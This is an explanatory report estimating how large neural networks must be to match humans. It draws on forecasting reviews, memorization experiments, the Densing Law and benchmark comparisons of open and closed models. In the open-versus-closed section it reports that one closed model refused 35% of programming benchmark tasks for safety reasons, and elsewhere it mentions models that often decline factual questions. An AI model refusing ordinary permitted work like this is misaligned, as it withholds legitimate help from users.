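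An upper bound of this kind is valid only if the expensive method works. Yudkowsky doubted that it did, and suspected that a GPT model scaled up to brain size would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something close to existing methods would probably work. They therefore disagreed mainly about whether large networks keep getting better, which only experiments can settle. Karnofsky also accepted in *Forecasting transformative AI* that the size estimate could be wrong and a smaller model might be big enough.

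### The 2026 review

The blogger Scott Alexander looked back at the dispute in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in 2026. By then, most people in the field expected AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, so a median in the 2050s looked too late. Alexander's explanation relies on John Crox, who in 2025 compared the forecast's assumptions with data and projections from Epoch AI. Effective compute is the amount of computation available multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it:

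| Growth per year | Bio Anchors | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Compute available for a training run | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Alexander describes the forecast as crossing 12 orders of magnitude. This takes 22 years at Cotra's growth rate of 3.6 times a year, and 12 years at the corrected rate of 10.7. Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress gives 13 years, so that estimate accounts for most of the error. Cotra's date was later than the 2042 that 22 years would give because she expected growth to slow as spending reached its limits. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into an updated version of Tom Davidson's model, which also includes AI speeding up research, the median forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

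Cotra warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the forecast. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 model had halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to two to three years, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on a broad goal. This moved the estimate in the wrong direction, but even a 16-month halving time means that efficiency grows only 1.7-fold a year. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 image classifier had become easy.

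Nostalgebraist had mentioned the thin evidence for this number in a critique of the forecast, but only in passing while arguing that the result depended on computer chips continuing to improve. Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, predicted that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also noted that she had entered important growth rates as single values, which made the forecast look more certain than it was. The forecast gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as the median in 2026.

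Alexander gives Yudkowsky partial credit. No new method had replaced large neural networks by 2026, and scaling had mostly continued to work, but Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date. He had reasoned that either deep learning would pay off quickly or researchers would look for something better, and deep learning does seem to be paying off quickly.

The verdict that Bio Anchors was about 20 years too late is provisional, because it comes from comparing the forecast with newer ones that could also be wrong. It also depends on treating AGI and transformative AI as nearly the same, although Cotra's definition of transformative AI requires the economy to grow at 20% to 30% a year. One reader of the review argued that about 2050 remains a reasonable median for growth that fast.

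### How much the record depends on brain size

A more accurate forecast date would not confirm that a model needs to be the size of the brain, because the date depends only weakly on model size. If data grows in proportion to parameters, training compute grows as the square of model size, so a model one tenth the size needs one hundredth of the compute. If available compute grows 10.7 times a year, that model arrives less than two years earlier, and a model one thousandth the size arrives only about six years earlier. The Chinchilla paradox also matters less for the date, since 2.5 orders of magnitude of compute amount to about two and a half years of growth.

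Alexander makes a similar point about horizon length. The estimate based on tasks lasting hours or days is close to the average of all the others, so dropping the rest hardly changes the date. He also argues that the shortest horizon can be ruled out, because models can already do most tasks that take a person seconds and are not AGI. This second argument is less convincing, because the length of the tasks a model can do is different from the length of the tasks it trained on. Cotra had already suggested in 2020 that skills learned on short tasks might carry over to longer ones.

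Faster algorithmic progress corrects most of the error in the forecast's date, but it also removes much of the reason to wait for a model as large as the brain. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of 59,000 in ten years. If this saving comes equally from fewer parameters and less data, the model shrinks by a factor of about 240. Cotra's figure of 300 trillion parameters in 2020 would fall to 1.2 trillion in 2030, far fewer than the brain has synapses. Nobody knows whether the saving divides equally, and some of it may come from better data or better use of the same parameters.

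## What needs parameters: facts and reasoning compared

Facts seem to take up a fixed number of parameters, which would limit how far better training can shrink a model. A model can work out 17 × 24 with a general method for multiplication, but it has to store the year a particular bridge opened because no method gives it. How small a network can be while matching human ability therefore depends on how much of that ability consists of stored facts and how much consists of methods for using them.

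### Bits per parameter

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people. Each person had a random gender, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. There were 263 possible employers, so specifying one takes $\log_2 263 = 8.0$ bits. All six facts together take 47.6 bits.

The researchers measured how much a model had stored using only its predictions for the words that carry these facts. If a model gives the right employer a probability of one half, it is missing 1 of the 8 bits needed to identify the employer and has stored the other 7.

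They trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on 10,000 to 10 million biographies. When each fact was repeated 1,000 times, usually in varied wording, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 repetitions, they stored only about 1 bit per parameter. After some fine-tuning, the models could answer questions about the people, so they hadn't just memorized sentences.

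*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter. The researchers trained models on random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, and added strings until the total amount memorized stopped rising. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

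The number of bits stored per parameter depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 in a similar experiment with random labels. The 2-bit figure is probably the most useful for comparing models with people, because it measures facts that a model can use. It is a little under half of the 4.7 bits estimated for a synapse's strength, so counting one parameter per synapse is reasonable for storage too.

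When Morris and colleagues switched to real text, the models memorized specific passages until they reached capacity. With still more text, they memorized less of it and relied more on general patterns. Large language models are trained on far more text than they can memorize. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model can hold 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens of its training text.

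### What a billion parameters can hold

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters can store 2 billion bits. The number of invented people whose facts would fit is

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{9}}{47.6} \approx 42 \text{ million},$$

which makes about 250 million separate facts. The model also has to learn which names exist. This takes about 2 more bits per person and lowers the total to 40 million people. The model is twice the size of the largest in the experiment, so the extrapolation is short.

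Real training is less efficient. The table applies other measurements by Allen-Zhu and Li to the same model, leaving out the cost of the names:

| Training | Bits of useful facts per parameter | People stored |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 repetitions of each fact | 2 | 42 million |
| The same, with parameters then rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | 15 million |
| 100 repetitions | 1 | 21 million |
| 100 repetitions, with seven eighths of the text junk | 0.05 | 1 million |
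| The same, with a marker on the useful text | 0.5 | 11 million |

The marker works like a web address at the top of a page. The model learned to store more from the marked text without any information about which sources were good.

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit in 7 billion parameters. The estimate is rough and works out to less than one bit per word. At the same two bits per parameter, a brain-sized model could hold 14,000 times as much.

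A model much smaller than the brain could store everything a person has heard or read. A 20-year-old has taken in at most about 520 million tokens. A token from a large vocabulary carries at most 17 bits, so the total is about 9 billion bits, which would take 4.4 billion parameters at 2 bits each. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Branwen is puzzled that the brain is so much larger than GPT-3. Facts learned from words can account for very little of that gap. Memories of sights, sounds and movements might take up much more, but nobody has measured them in bits or parameters.

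### The Densing Law

Scores on standard tests have risen quickly among models of the same size. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, track this with a measure they call capability density:

$$\text{density} = \frac{\text{effective size}}{\text{actual size}}$$

A model's effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. An 8-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 24-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

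To find effective sizes, the researchers trained six small reference models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to their loss on the test answers. Models this small mostly guess on hard tests, so they used larger open models to work out how scores depend on loss. They then combined the two curves to estimate how large a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would have to be to get a given score. They used five tests, covering exam questions, logic, mathematics and programming.

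Among 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. MiniCPM, with 2.4 billion parameters, did about as well as the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model released four months earlier. The published version of the study covers 51 models from February 2023 to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, density grows 11-fold in a year and about 170-fold over the period studied.

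Some of this growth comes from training on more text. Qwen3-8B trained on 36 trillion tokens, 36 times as many as the reference models. If the corrected Chinchilla formula applied to Qwen3-8B, the extra text alone would make it match a reference model with 29 billion parameters, giving it a density of 3.6. But even unlimited text would raise its density only to about 7, so most of the 170-fold growth must have other causes, such as better text and better training methods. Xiao and colleagues warn that the rate depends on the choice of tests and reference models. Developers may also favor training text that resembles popular tests, which would raise scores more than general ability.

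### Obscure facts do not follow the trend

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested whether models have also become better at storing facts for their size. Its 1,400 questions cover seven levels of obscurity and ask for facts that a model can't work out, such as the founding year of a small museum or the specialty of a little-known computer scientist. Li later removed 89 ambiguous or faulty questions.

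Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the score rose by 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in total parameters. The fitted line gives about 24% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 72% for one with 1 trillion. It would reach 100% at around 60 trillion parameters, so the trend must flatten before models reach the size of the brain.

A model's storage capacity grows in proportion to its size, but its score rises only with the logarithm of its size, because some facts appear in text far more often than others. Models store the common facts first, and a larger model adds many more facts that are each much rarer. The pattern also comes partly from the test's design, because Li sorted the questions by which of six increasingly capable models could answer them.

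A model may not have stored every fact about a famous subject. For prominent places and institutions, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time. Web pages often mention a famous bridge but seldom say when it opened. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a model needs to see each fact many times to store it.

In mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, while active parameters explained 41%. Allen-Zhu and Li had similarly found that a model with 32 experts stored nearly as much as a dense model of the same total size, even though it used only 8.8% of its parameters at a time. The total count is therefore the better measure of a model's size for knowledge.

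Li then looked at 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, the score rose by 0.13 points per month, which is too little to distinguish from zero. If density had doubled every 3.5 months for these facts as well, the score would have risen by 1.29 points per month. Li made the same comparison using developers' published scores on other tests:

| Test | Change per month at fixed size |
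|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | +1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | +0.82 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | +0.58 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | +0.03 |

The SimpleQA figure comes from only ten models, but it agrees with Li's own test.

Li is the paper's only author and produced the first version with AI coding agents in about four days. Two LessWrong users, Sturb and LawrenceC, reran the analysis in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*. They flagged about 9% of the questions as ambiguous or wrong and found that the scoring differed from the paper's description in a way that inflated small models' scores. Li corrected both problems. The lack of improvement over time held up in every check Sturb and LawrenceC tried, including comparisons within a single developer's models, but Li's size estimates for closed models did not.

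Recall also gives only a rough estimate of any one model's size. In the corrected version, the 90% range for a size inferred from a score runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times the estimate. The trend across 100 models is more reliable than the estimate for any one model.

Newer models might have stored more facts but declined to answer more often, which would hide an improvement because the current scoring treats a refusal and a wrong answer alike. Li's original version took points off for wrong answers, which favors cautious models, but it showed no gain either.

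### Why both findings can be true

Models score well on the tests behind the Densing Law mostly by using methods that work on many questions. A model that has learned a general way to add fractions doesn't need to store examples, and better training can find methods that use fewer parameters. But a model has to store each founding year separately, and specifying one year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits, or 4.5 parameters at 2 bits each, no matter how good the training is. A new small model can therefore reason much better than an old one of the same size without recalling more obscure facts.

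Li concludes that stored knowledge can't be compressed. The capacity experiments support this as a limit, but the trend may also be missing because developers have little commercial reason to train on very rare facts, as a commenter on the LessWrong check pointed out. The experiments with junk text show that how a model is trained can change the number of useful facts it stores by a factor of ten. Future models might therefore recall more obscure facts at the same size, until they reach the limit.

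### The best size for knowledge and for code

If facts need parameters more than skills do, the compute-optimal size should depend on what a model is for. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji et al., 2025) tested this by repeating the Chinchilla study's equal-compute experiments with models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets. It measured loss on the answers to specific tasks as well as on general text. The best model for questions about facts was larger than the usual optimum and trained on less text, while the best model for programming, which stood in for reasoning, was smaller and trained on more text.

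The training text contained about three times as much factual material as code, which might have caused the difference. To test this, the researchers varied the proportions at the smallest budget. A larger share of either kind of text raised the best model size for that skill, but when the shares were equal, the best size was still larger for facts than for code. The researchers suspect that code is easier to compress.

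The effect is modest. At the smallest compute budget, the choice of training and test material changed the best model size by up to almost 50%. At the three largest budgets, the choice of test material still changed it by more than 10%. A compute-optimal model for programming is therefore only slightly smaller than one for general text. But the experiment measured the best model size for a fixed budget, so it doesn't show how small a model can be and still learn a skill. Programming also draws on facts, such as the names of functions, so it is an imperfect stand-in for reasoning.

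### Small models that reason for longer

The best evidence that reasoning needs few parameters comes from small models trained to write out long solutions before answering. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) introduced VibeThinker-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics contest for high-school students, it beat DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion. Training it cost less than $8,000, apparently not counting the base model. Its developers fine-tuned it to produce varied solutions, then used reinforcement learning to make the ones that worked more likely.

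*VibeThinker-3B* (2026) reports that a successor with 3 billion parameters scored 97.1% on AIME 2026 using an extra procedure called CLR. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, CLR raised the model's score only from 70.2% to 72.9%, well behind the best large models. The paper suggests that strong reasoning doesn't strictly require a large model, but it doesn't claim that this model matches large ones in general knowledge.

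Answering GPQA questions requires knowing a lot of physics, chemistry and biology, whereas a math contest problem includes everything specific to it and requires only a limited set of techniques. Extra reasoning can help a model use the facts it has stored, but it can't supply a missing one. In Li's tests, turning on a model's reasoning mode raised the score on obscure facts by only 2.3 points on average and didn't help on the hardest questions.

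Making many attempts also has limits. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) collected 80 solutions to each of 186 recent contest problems, then used an automatic checker without access to the answers to choose one:

| Model | A correct answer among 80 attempts | Correct after choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 94.6% | 86.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 72.6% | 58.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 91.9% | 75.8% |
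| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 93.5% | 81.7% |

The Qwen model, with 35 billion total parameters and 3 billion active, found a correct answer to 176 problems, but the checker picked a wrong answer for 15 of them. Even so, these models solve problems that most adults can't, with less than 1/2,800 as many parameters as the brain has synapses.

### Looking facts up

A small model could also make up for missing knowledge by searching for it. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with and without web search on 899 questions from 261 fields. Search helped in all five comparisons, but only by 1.5 to 5.2 points. The best score in the main ranking was 53%, so there was plenty of room to improve.

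Each question makes several claims about a subject and asks which combination is right, so finding one fact is rarely enough. Jin and colleagues also kept only questions that at least three of five leading models got wrong, which may have removed those that a quick search would solve. Search would probably help more with Li's questions about founding years. The small gains still suggest that access to information does little to make up for not understanding a subject.

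*Co-LMLM* (2026) describes another approach, in which a model learns from the start of training to fetch facts from a database as it writes, instead of memorizing them. The model predicted text better and got more facts right than standard models, and still did well on tests of language understanding. People can also correct or delete an entry in the database without retraining the model.

*Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) describes a model that keeps rare facts in extra parameters. A core of 160 million parameters handles common knowledge and reasoning. A memory bank holds another 4.6 billion parameters, and the model fetches only a small part of them for any given text. Training both takes less than 1.7 times the compute of training the core alone. Running the model takes little compute, but the whole model is about 30 times the size of the core.

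### The cognitive core

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, took this idea further in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that models are large mainly because they memorize so much low-quality internet text. He suggested that developers could remove most of this memorized knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" that can reason and look up the facts it needs. The core would still need some basic knowledge, because it couldn't reason well if it had to look everything up. Karpathy guessed that about a billion parameters might be enough for such a core.

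The experiments in which junk text crowded out useful facts support part of the diagnosis. The VibeThinker models can do advanced mathematical reasoning with 1.5 billion to 3 billion parameters. *HRM-Text* (2026) reports that a compact model that reuses its layers did well on mathematics without the trillions of training tokens that developers normally use. The model did less well on broad knowledge. Its developers propose connecting a model like it to a separate store of facts but have not yet done so.

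The main objection is that reasoning may depend on broad knowledge. A doctor can look up a rare disease only after suspecting it, which requires knowing many diseases and how they differ. A programmer who has never heard of a technique won't search for it. Experts also use a large store of examples to recognize familiar patterns without working through them step by step. If most problem-solving works this way, a core with a search engine, however clever, would struggle to know what to look up. The GPQA results and the small benefit from web search both support this objection.

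Nobody has shown that knowledge and reasoning can be separated cleanly. In ordinary training, a model learns both from the same text and stores them in the same parameters. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* notes that there is little evidence on how much each depends on model size. A small reasoning model might also need a large model to produce its training examples, in which case a much bigger network would still have to learn first.

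A reasonable guess is that a core of a few billion parameters can handle self-contained problems, while work that draws on many fields takes considerably more, though even that work may not require a network as large as the brain. Adding the 7 billion parameters estimated for Wikipedia and textbooks to a core of 1 billion gives 8 billion, or 1/12,500 of the brain's synapse count. If the estimate for stored knowledge were too low by a factor of 100, the total would still be about 700 billion, less than a hundredth of that count. If such work needed more parameters than that, the reason would have to be something other than textbook facts, such as practical skills or the ability to learn quickly from little data.

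## Sizes and abilities of released models

Counting stored facts gives only a rough guess at how large a network must be to match a person. Comparing the sizes and abilities of released models is a more direct check. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters for anyone to download, so the sizes of these models are known. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the sizes of their best models secret, so outsiders can only estimate them.

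### Sizes and training text since GPT-3

The largest open models store many more parameters than GPT-3 but use fewer for each token. GPT-3, from 2020, used all 175 billion of its parameters for every token. Kimi K3, a mixture-of-experts model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026, stores 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion per token. At 2 FLOP per active parameter, K3 does about 40% less computation per token than GPT-3.

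Some developers also disclose how much text they used for training. The most recent figures in the table come from *Kimi K2* (2025), *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Korean *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) and the Japanese *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026). Kimi K2.5 is Kimi K2 trained further on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
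|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 70 billion | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 29 | 29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 70 billion | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 210 | 210 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 8 billion | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 480 | 16 |
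| Trinity Large | 2026 | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1,300 | 43 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 30.5 trillion | 950 | 31 |
| Solar Open 2 | 2026 | 250 billion | 15 billion | 10 trillion | 670 | 40 |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 2026 | 8 billion | 8 billion | 10.5 trillion | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B | 2026 | 32 billion | 3 billion | 10.5 trillion | 3,500 | 330 |

Developers now train dense models on far more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal, mainly because small models take little compute to run. Qwen3-8B was trained on 225 times as many tokens per parameter as Chinchilla.

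The optimum is harder to determine for mixture-of-experts models. Kimi K2 looks heavily overtrained if we count only active parameters and slightly undertrained if we count all of them, but the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter comes from dense models and may not apply to either count. The forum estimate for a brain-sized mixture-of-experts model is a rough alternative. For a model that uses 1 in 32 of its parameters, as Kimi K2 nearly does, it gives 240 tokens per active parameter, or about 350 after an adjustment for very large compute budgets. By this estimate, Kimi K2 was trained on only 1.4 to 2 times the optimal amount of text, and Kimi K2.5 on about 3 to 4 times.

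Training Kimi K2 took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, nearly ten times as much as GPT-3. By Carlsmith's central estimate, that is about three times the computation a human brain performs by age 32.

NVIDIA (2026), which hosts Kimi K3, lists the amount of training text as undisclosed. K3 would have needed about 50 trillion tokens to match Kimi K2's ratio of tokens to active parameters. However, Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports that Moonshot AI adjusted the ratio for the new design, so K3's may well differ.

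### Released models beside the brain

Every open model is much smaller than the brain by either parameter count. The table compares several large open models with the brain's $10^{14}$ synapses. The size of DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, that of Ergo from Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*, and that of Mistral Large 3 from The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model*. The smallest model in the table is from *K2-Horizon* (2026).

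| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Synapses per total parameter | Synapses per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 36 | 960 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 63 | 2,000 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 91 | 1,800 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 150 | 2,400 |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 375 billion | 23 billion | 270 | 4,300 |

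Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max is nearly as large as K3. Its biggest version has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*.

The last column of the table overstates the gap because it compares the parameters a model uses for one token with all the synapses in the brain. If only 1 to 10% of synapses are active at a time, the brain has 10 to 100 times as many active synapses as K3 has active parameters.

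Comparing storage gives a gap of about the same size as comparing total counts. Tom's Hardware reports in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* that K3's parameters take up about 1.56 terabytes. That works out to 4.5 bits per parameter, close to the 4.7 bits that Bartol and colleagues estimated for the strength of a synapse. The estimate of 105 to 190 terabytes for the brain's synapses is 67 to 122 times K3's storage. This is larger than the factor of 36 from the total counts only because the storage estimate assumes more than $10^{14}$ synapses.

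If we count only the brain's language areas, the gap nearly disappears. They have roughly 10 trillion synapses, less than four times K3's total.

Models can also produce text much faster than people speak while doing less computation per second than the brain. Ergo writes more than 400 tokens per second on Amazon's servers, about 80 times the pace of ordinary speech. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, this takes $4.4 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP per second, or 1/23 of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain.

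### Estimates of closed models' sizes

OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-4, its main model of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that it has 1.8 trillion parameters. In December 2024, Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch, estimated the sizes of two newer models from their price and speed. A larger model needs more computation and memory traffic for each token, so it is slower and costs more to run.

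Erdil estimated from price and speed that GPT-4o has about 200 billion parameters, but thought this could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which gives a range of roughly 100 billion to 400 billion. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o, compared with $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $60 for the original GPT-4. GPT-4o generated 100 to 150 tokens per second, while GPT-4 Turbo generated at most 55. Erdil calculated the cost of running GPT-4, and hypothetical smaller versions of it, on chips that rent for $3 an hour. A version about one eighth the size best fitted GPT-4o's price and speed. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower than GPT-4o and cost $15 per million output tokens, and Erdil guessed that it has about 400 billion parameters.

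Those estimates are now two years old, and Erdil did not expect models to stay that small. He gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation would be larger than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that the largest models would grow less than tenfold over the following three years.

Erdil estimated that a brain-sized version of GPT-4, with about 100 trillion parameters, could have produced 10 to 20 tokens per second on 2024 hardware, at a price of about $3,000 per million tokens. A person talking at five tokens per second would take 56 hours to say a million tokens, so the model would cost about $54 per hour of speech. Erdil thought most customers would do better with a model of 1 trillion to 10 trillion parameters that reasons for longer. Brain-sized models may therefore be missing from the market because they are too expensive, in which case their absence is little evidence about whether they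 would be more capable.

The second method estimates a model's total size from how many obscure facts it can recall, since recall depends mainly on total size. Li applied it to 97 closed models. To check the method, Li predicted the size of each open model using the other open models. The prediction was within a factor of two for 72% of them and a factor of three for 86%. A closed model with an estimate of 3 trillion parameters could plausibly have anywhere from 1 trillion to 9 trillion.

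Several closed models appeared larger than the largest open model in the study, which had 1.6 trillion parameters. For models that often refuse to answer, the size estimate is only a lower bound. Li gave no estimate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, because using that model to sort the questions by difficulty had inflated its score. The method would also fail for a brain-sized model, because the fitted line would put its score above 100%.

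Prices give another reason to doubt that any closed model on sale is as large as the brain. K3 costs about half as much to use as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and a third as much as its more capable Claude Fable 5, according to @IT. A dense model with $10^{14}$ parameters would do nearly 1,000 times as much computation per token as K3, so Anthropic could hardly sell it for three times K3's price. A mixture-of-experts model of that size is harder to rule out, because most of its parameters would be idle at any moment, but it would still need about 36 times as much memory as K3. Closed models could still be several times larger than K3.

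### How close open models come to closed ones

If closed models were far more capable than open ones, the sizes of the open ones would say little about what human-level performance requires. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the download, compares K3 with the best closed models of July 2026:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.5% | 92.6% | 94.1% |
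| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 91.2% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work at a computer's command line) | 88.3% | 88.0% | 88.8% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5% | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools (expert questions in many fields) | 43.5% | 53.3% | 44.5% |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 23.4% | 28.6% | 32.3% |

Another test, GDPval-AA, rates models by comparing the quality of their office work. K3's rating was 1,686 and Fable 5's was 1,747. On the usual scale for such ratings, K3 should win a share of

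$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(1747-1686)/400}} \approx 0.41$$

of direct comparisons between the two.

Moonshot AI ran some of these tests itself, and not always under equal conditions. When Fable 5 refuses a request for safety reasons, a weaker model answers instead. This happened on 35% of the tasks in SWE-Marathon, a programming test on which K3 scored higher. In independent testing by Vals AI, K3 came second of 39 models on one index, according to Neurohive, but tenth on a newer version of it, according to @IT. Moonshot AI's announcement of the model, *Kimi K3* (2026), acknowledges that K3 trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

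The gap between open and closed models is easier to interpret as time. For each open model, the engineer Sebastian Raschka looked for the first closed model to reach the same score on a fixed index. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* gives the results up to 3 December 2026. The best open model on that date was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points.

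Epoch AI found a similar gap with an index of its own, as did Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, using the length of software tasks that models can finish. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models did relatively worse when the questions were private:

| Measure | How far open models trail closed ones |
|---|---|
| Raschka, on 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
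| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

Developers can't easily train for a private test, so the larger gap may be closer to the truth for unfamiliar work.

A lead of this length doesn't require much larger models. By the Densing Law's doubling time of 3.5 months, a three- or four-month lead is worth about a factor of two in size, and a ten-month lead about a factor of seven. Closed models could have that advantage because they are larger, because their developers train them better, or both. Even a model seven times K3's size would have only 20 trillion parameters, a fifth of the brain's synapse count.

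### Size and ability among open models

Moonshot AI made K3 large because it thought size still mattered. According to GenAI Assembling, the company's technical report argues that most open models had stayed at around 1 trillion parameters while developers improved their later training and let them reason for longer. The report predicted that open models would become more alike and fall further behind closed ones if developers kept improving methods without making models larger. K3 has 2.8 times as many total parameters as Kimi K2 and more than three times as many active ones. Its better design also reaches the same loss with about 2.5 times less compute.

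Smaller open models score lower on average. Tom's Hardware notes that in Mozilla's report, the best open model that fits on one server scores 52.6 and the best that fits on a single chip scores 40. These are 10 and 23 points below the top score. However, developers usually use less compute to train small models, so size may not explain the whole difference.

Better methods can also make up for a large difference in size. Amazon's Ergo, released in December 2026, has about as many total parameters as Kimi K2 did in July 2025, but Amazon estimates that it uses compute 19.6 times as efficiently on new code. Before further training, Ergo predicted code about as well as Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a loss of 0.1559 per byte compared with 0.1564. Mint reports that the finished Kimi model did better on three programming tests, including DeepSWE. Differences in the two models' further training may explain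 this.

Solar Open 2 has less than a sixth as many parameters as DeepSeek V4 Pro but nearly equals it on a test of Korean office work. It scored 86.8, while the previous Solar model scored 3.4. But its developers designed it for Korean and for this kind of work, so the result is better evidence of what specialized small models can do than of what general ones can.

*K2-Horizon* reports that its model, which has 375 billion parameters, about an eighth of K3's total, ranked first or second among open models on most tests of programming and multi-step tool use when it came out in November 2026. It also beat two versions of GPT-5.6 on a test of banking tasks. It did less well on expert science questions, and all three closed models in the comparison answered more factual questions correctly, though K2-Horizon was better at avoiding made-up answers. This pattern fits the evidence that facts need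 more parameters than skills do.

### Comparisons with people

On many tests of knowledge and problem-solving, models much smaller than the brain already score higher than people. K3, for instance, got 93.5% on GPQA Diamond. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant subject got about 65% on the wider set of GPQA questions.

Even smaller models can do well in mathematics contests. Mistral's 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3 model scored 85% on AIME 2025, according to The Decoder. It has about one parameter for every 7,000 synapses in the brain.

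Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of Kimi K2 trained to reason at length and use tools, scored 60.2% on BrowseComp, which tests searching the web for facts that are hard to find. People scored 29.2%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records*. The model leads partly because it can make 200 to 300 searches and other tool calls in a row. Within a year, K3 scored 91.2%.

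These scores support the 2022 claim for performance on tasks, but not for learning. Kimi K2 was trained on tens of thousands of times more text than a 20-year-old has encountered, and a person with that much practice might do far better.

The research group METR measures how long software tasks take human experts and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla estimates that closed models had reached tasks of 8 to 12 hours by September 2026, and that open models reach the same level about four months later. A 50% success rate is low for many jobs, although a person can often check the result or ask the model to try again.

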